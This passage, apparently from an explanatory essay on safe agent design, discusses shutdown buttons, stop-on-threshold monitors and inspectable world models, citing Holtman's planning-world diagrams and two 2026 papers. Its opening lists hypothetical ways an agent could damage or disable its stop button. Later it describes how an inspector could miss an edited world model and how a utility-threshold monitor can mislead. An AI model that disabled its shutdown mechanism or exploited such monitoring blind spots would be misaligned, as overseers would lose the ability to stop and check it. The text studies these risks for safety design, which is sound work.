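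- It has some other incentive, such as a use for the button's parts.
- Its learned model is wrong in a way that makes a harmful action look harmless.
- It damages the button by chance while exploring.

He doesn't think any technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, and recommends giving a powerful agent several independent safety mechanisms. An agent that does its own editing faces the same three risks. It also has the edited and unedited models side by side, so it may more easily notice the edit's drawbacks.

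### What an inspector can see

A separate engine is easier to justify when people need to check the result. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes criteria for evaluating agents built on language models and recommends storing an agent's world model outside the language model, where developers can examine it. It calls current agents' self-models fragmentary, but it uses "self-model" to mean a record of what the agent can do and how certain it is, rather than a prediction of its next choice.

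Holtman uses two diagrams per agent for a similar reason. Comparing the learning world with the planning world shows exactly what the designer has changed, which a single diagram would hide. People can also monitor the expected utility of the engine's best plan. In one of his designs, the agent stops automatically if this number rises above a set limit, in case the agent has suddenly become much more powerful. But the number is only as reliable as the planning world. In Newcomb's problem, the deleting engine at first forecast $991,000 for an agent that was going to win about $11,000.

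An inspector who sees only the edited model may not notice that the engine deleted the predictor, because the model would look the same if she had never been there. Fiona's rule is a single equation that anyone can read, and her graph still shows the predictor. But if Fiona had to find the arrows herself, the inspector would also have to check how she found them.

*Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) describes an agent with a world model that people can read and test. One component chooses the actions. Another, which never acts, maintains a Python program that predicts the effect of each available action. After every step, the system compares the prediction for the chosen action with what happened, and it can request a better program if the two differ.

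The design isn't meant to deal with self-reference, but it has a weakness that matters here. The system tests only the predictions for actions that the agent takes, and the agent tends to skip actions that the program predicts will fail. If one of these predictions is wrong, the agent may never take the action and so never discover the mistake.
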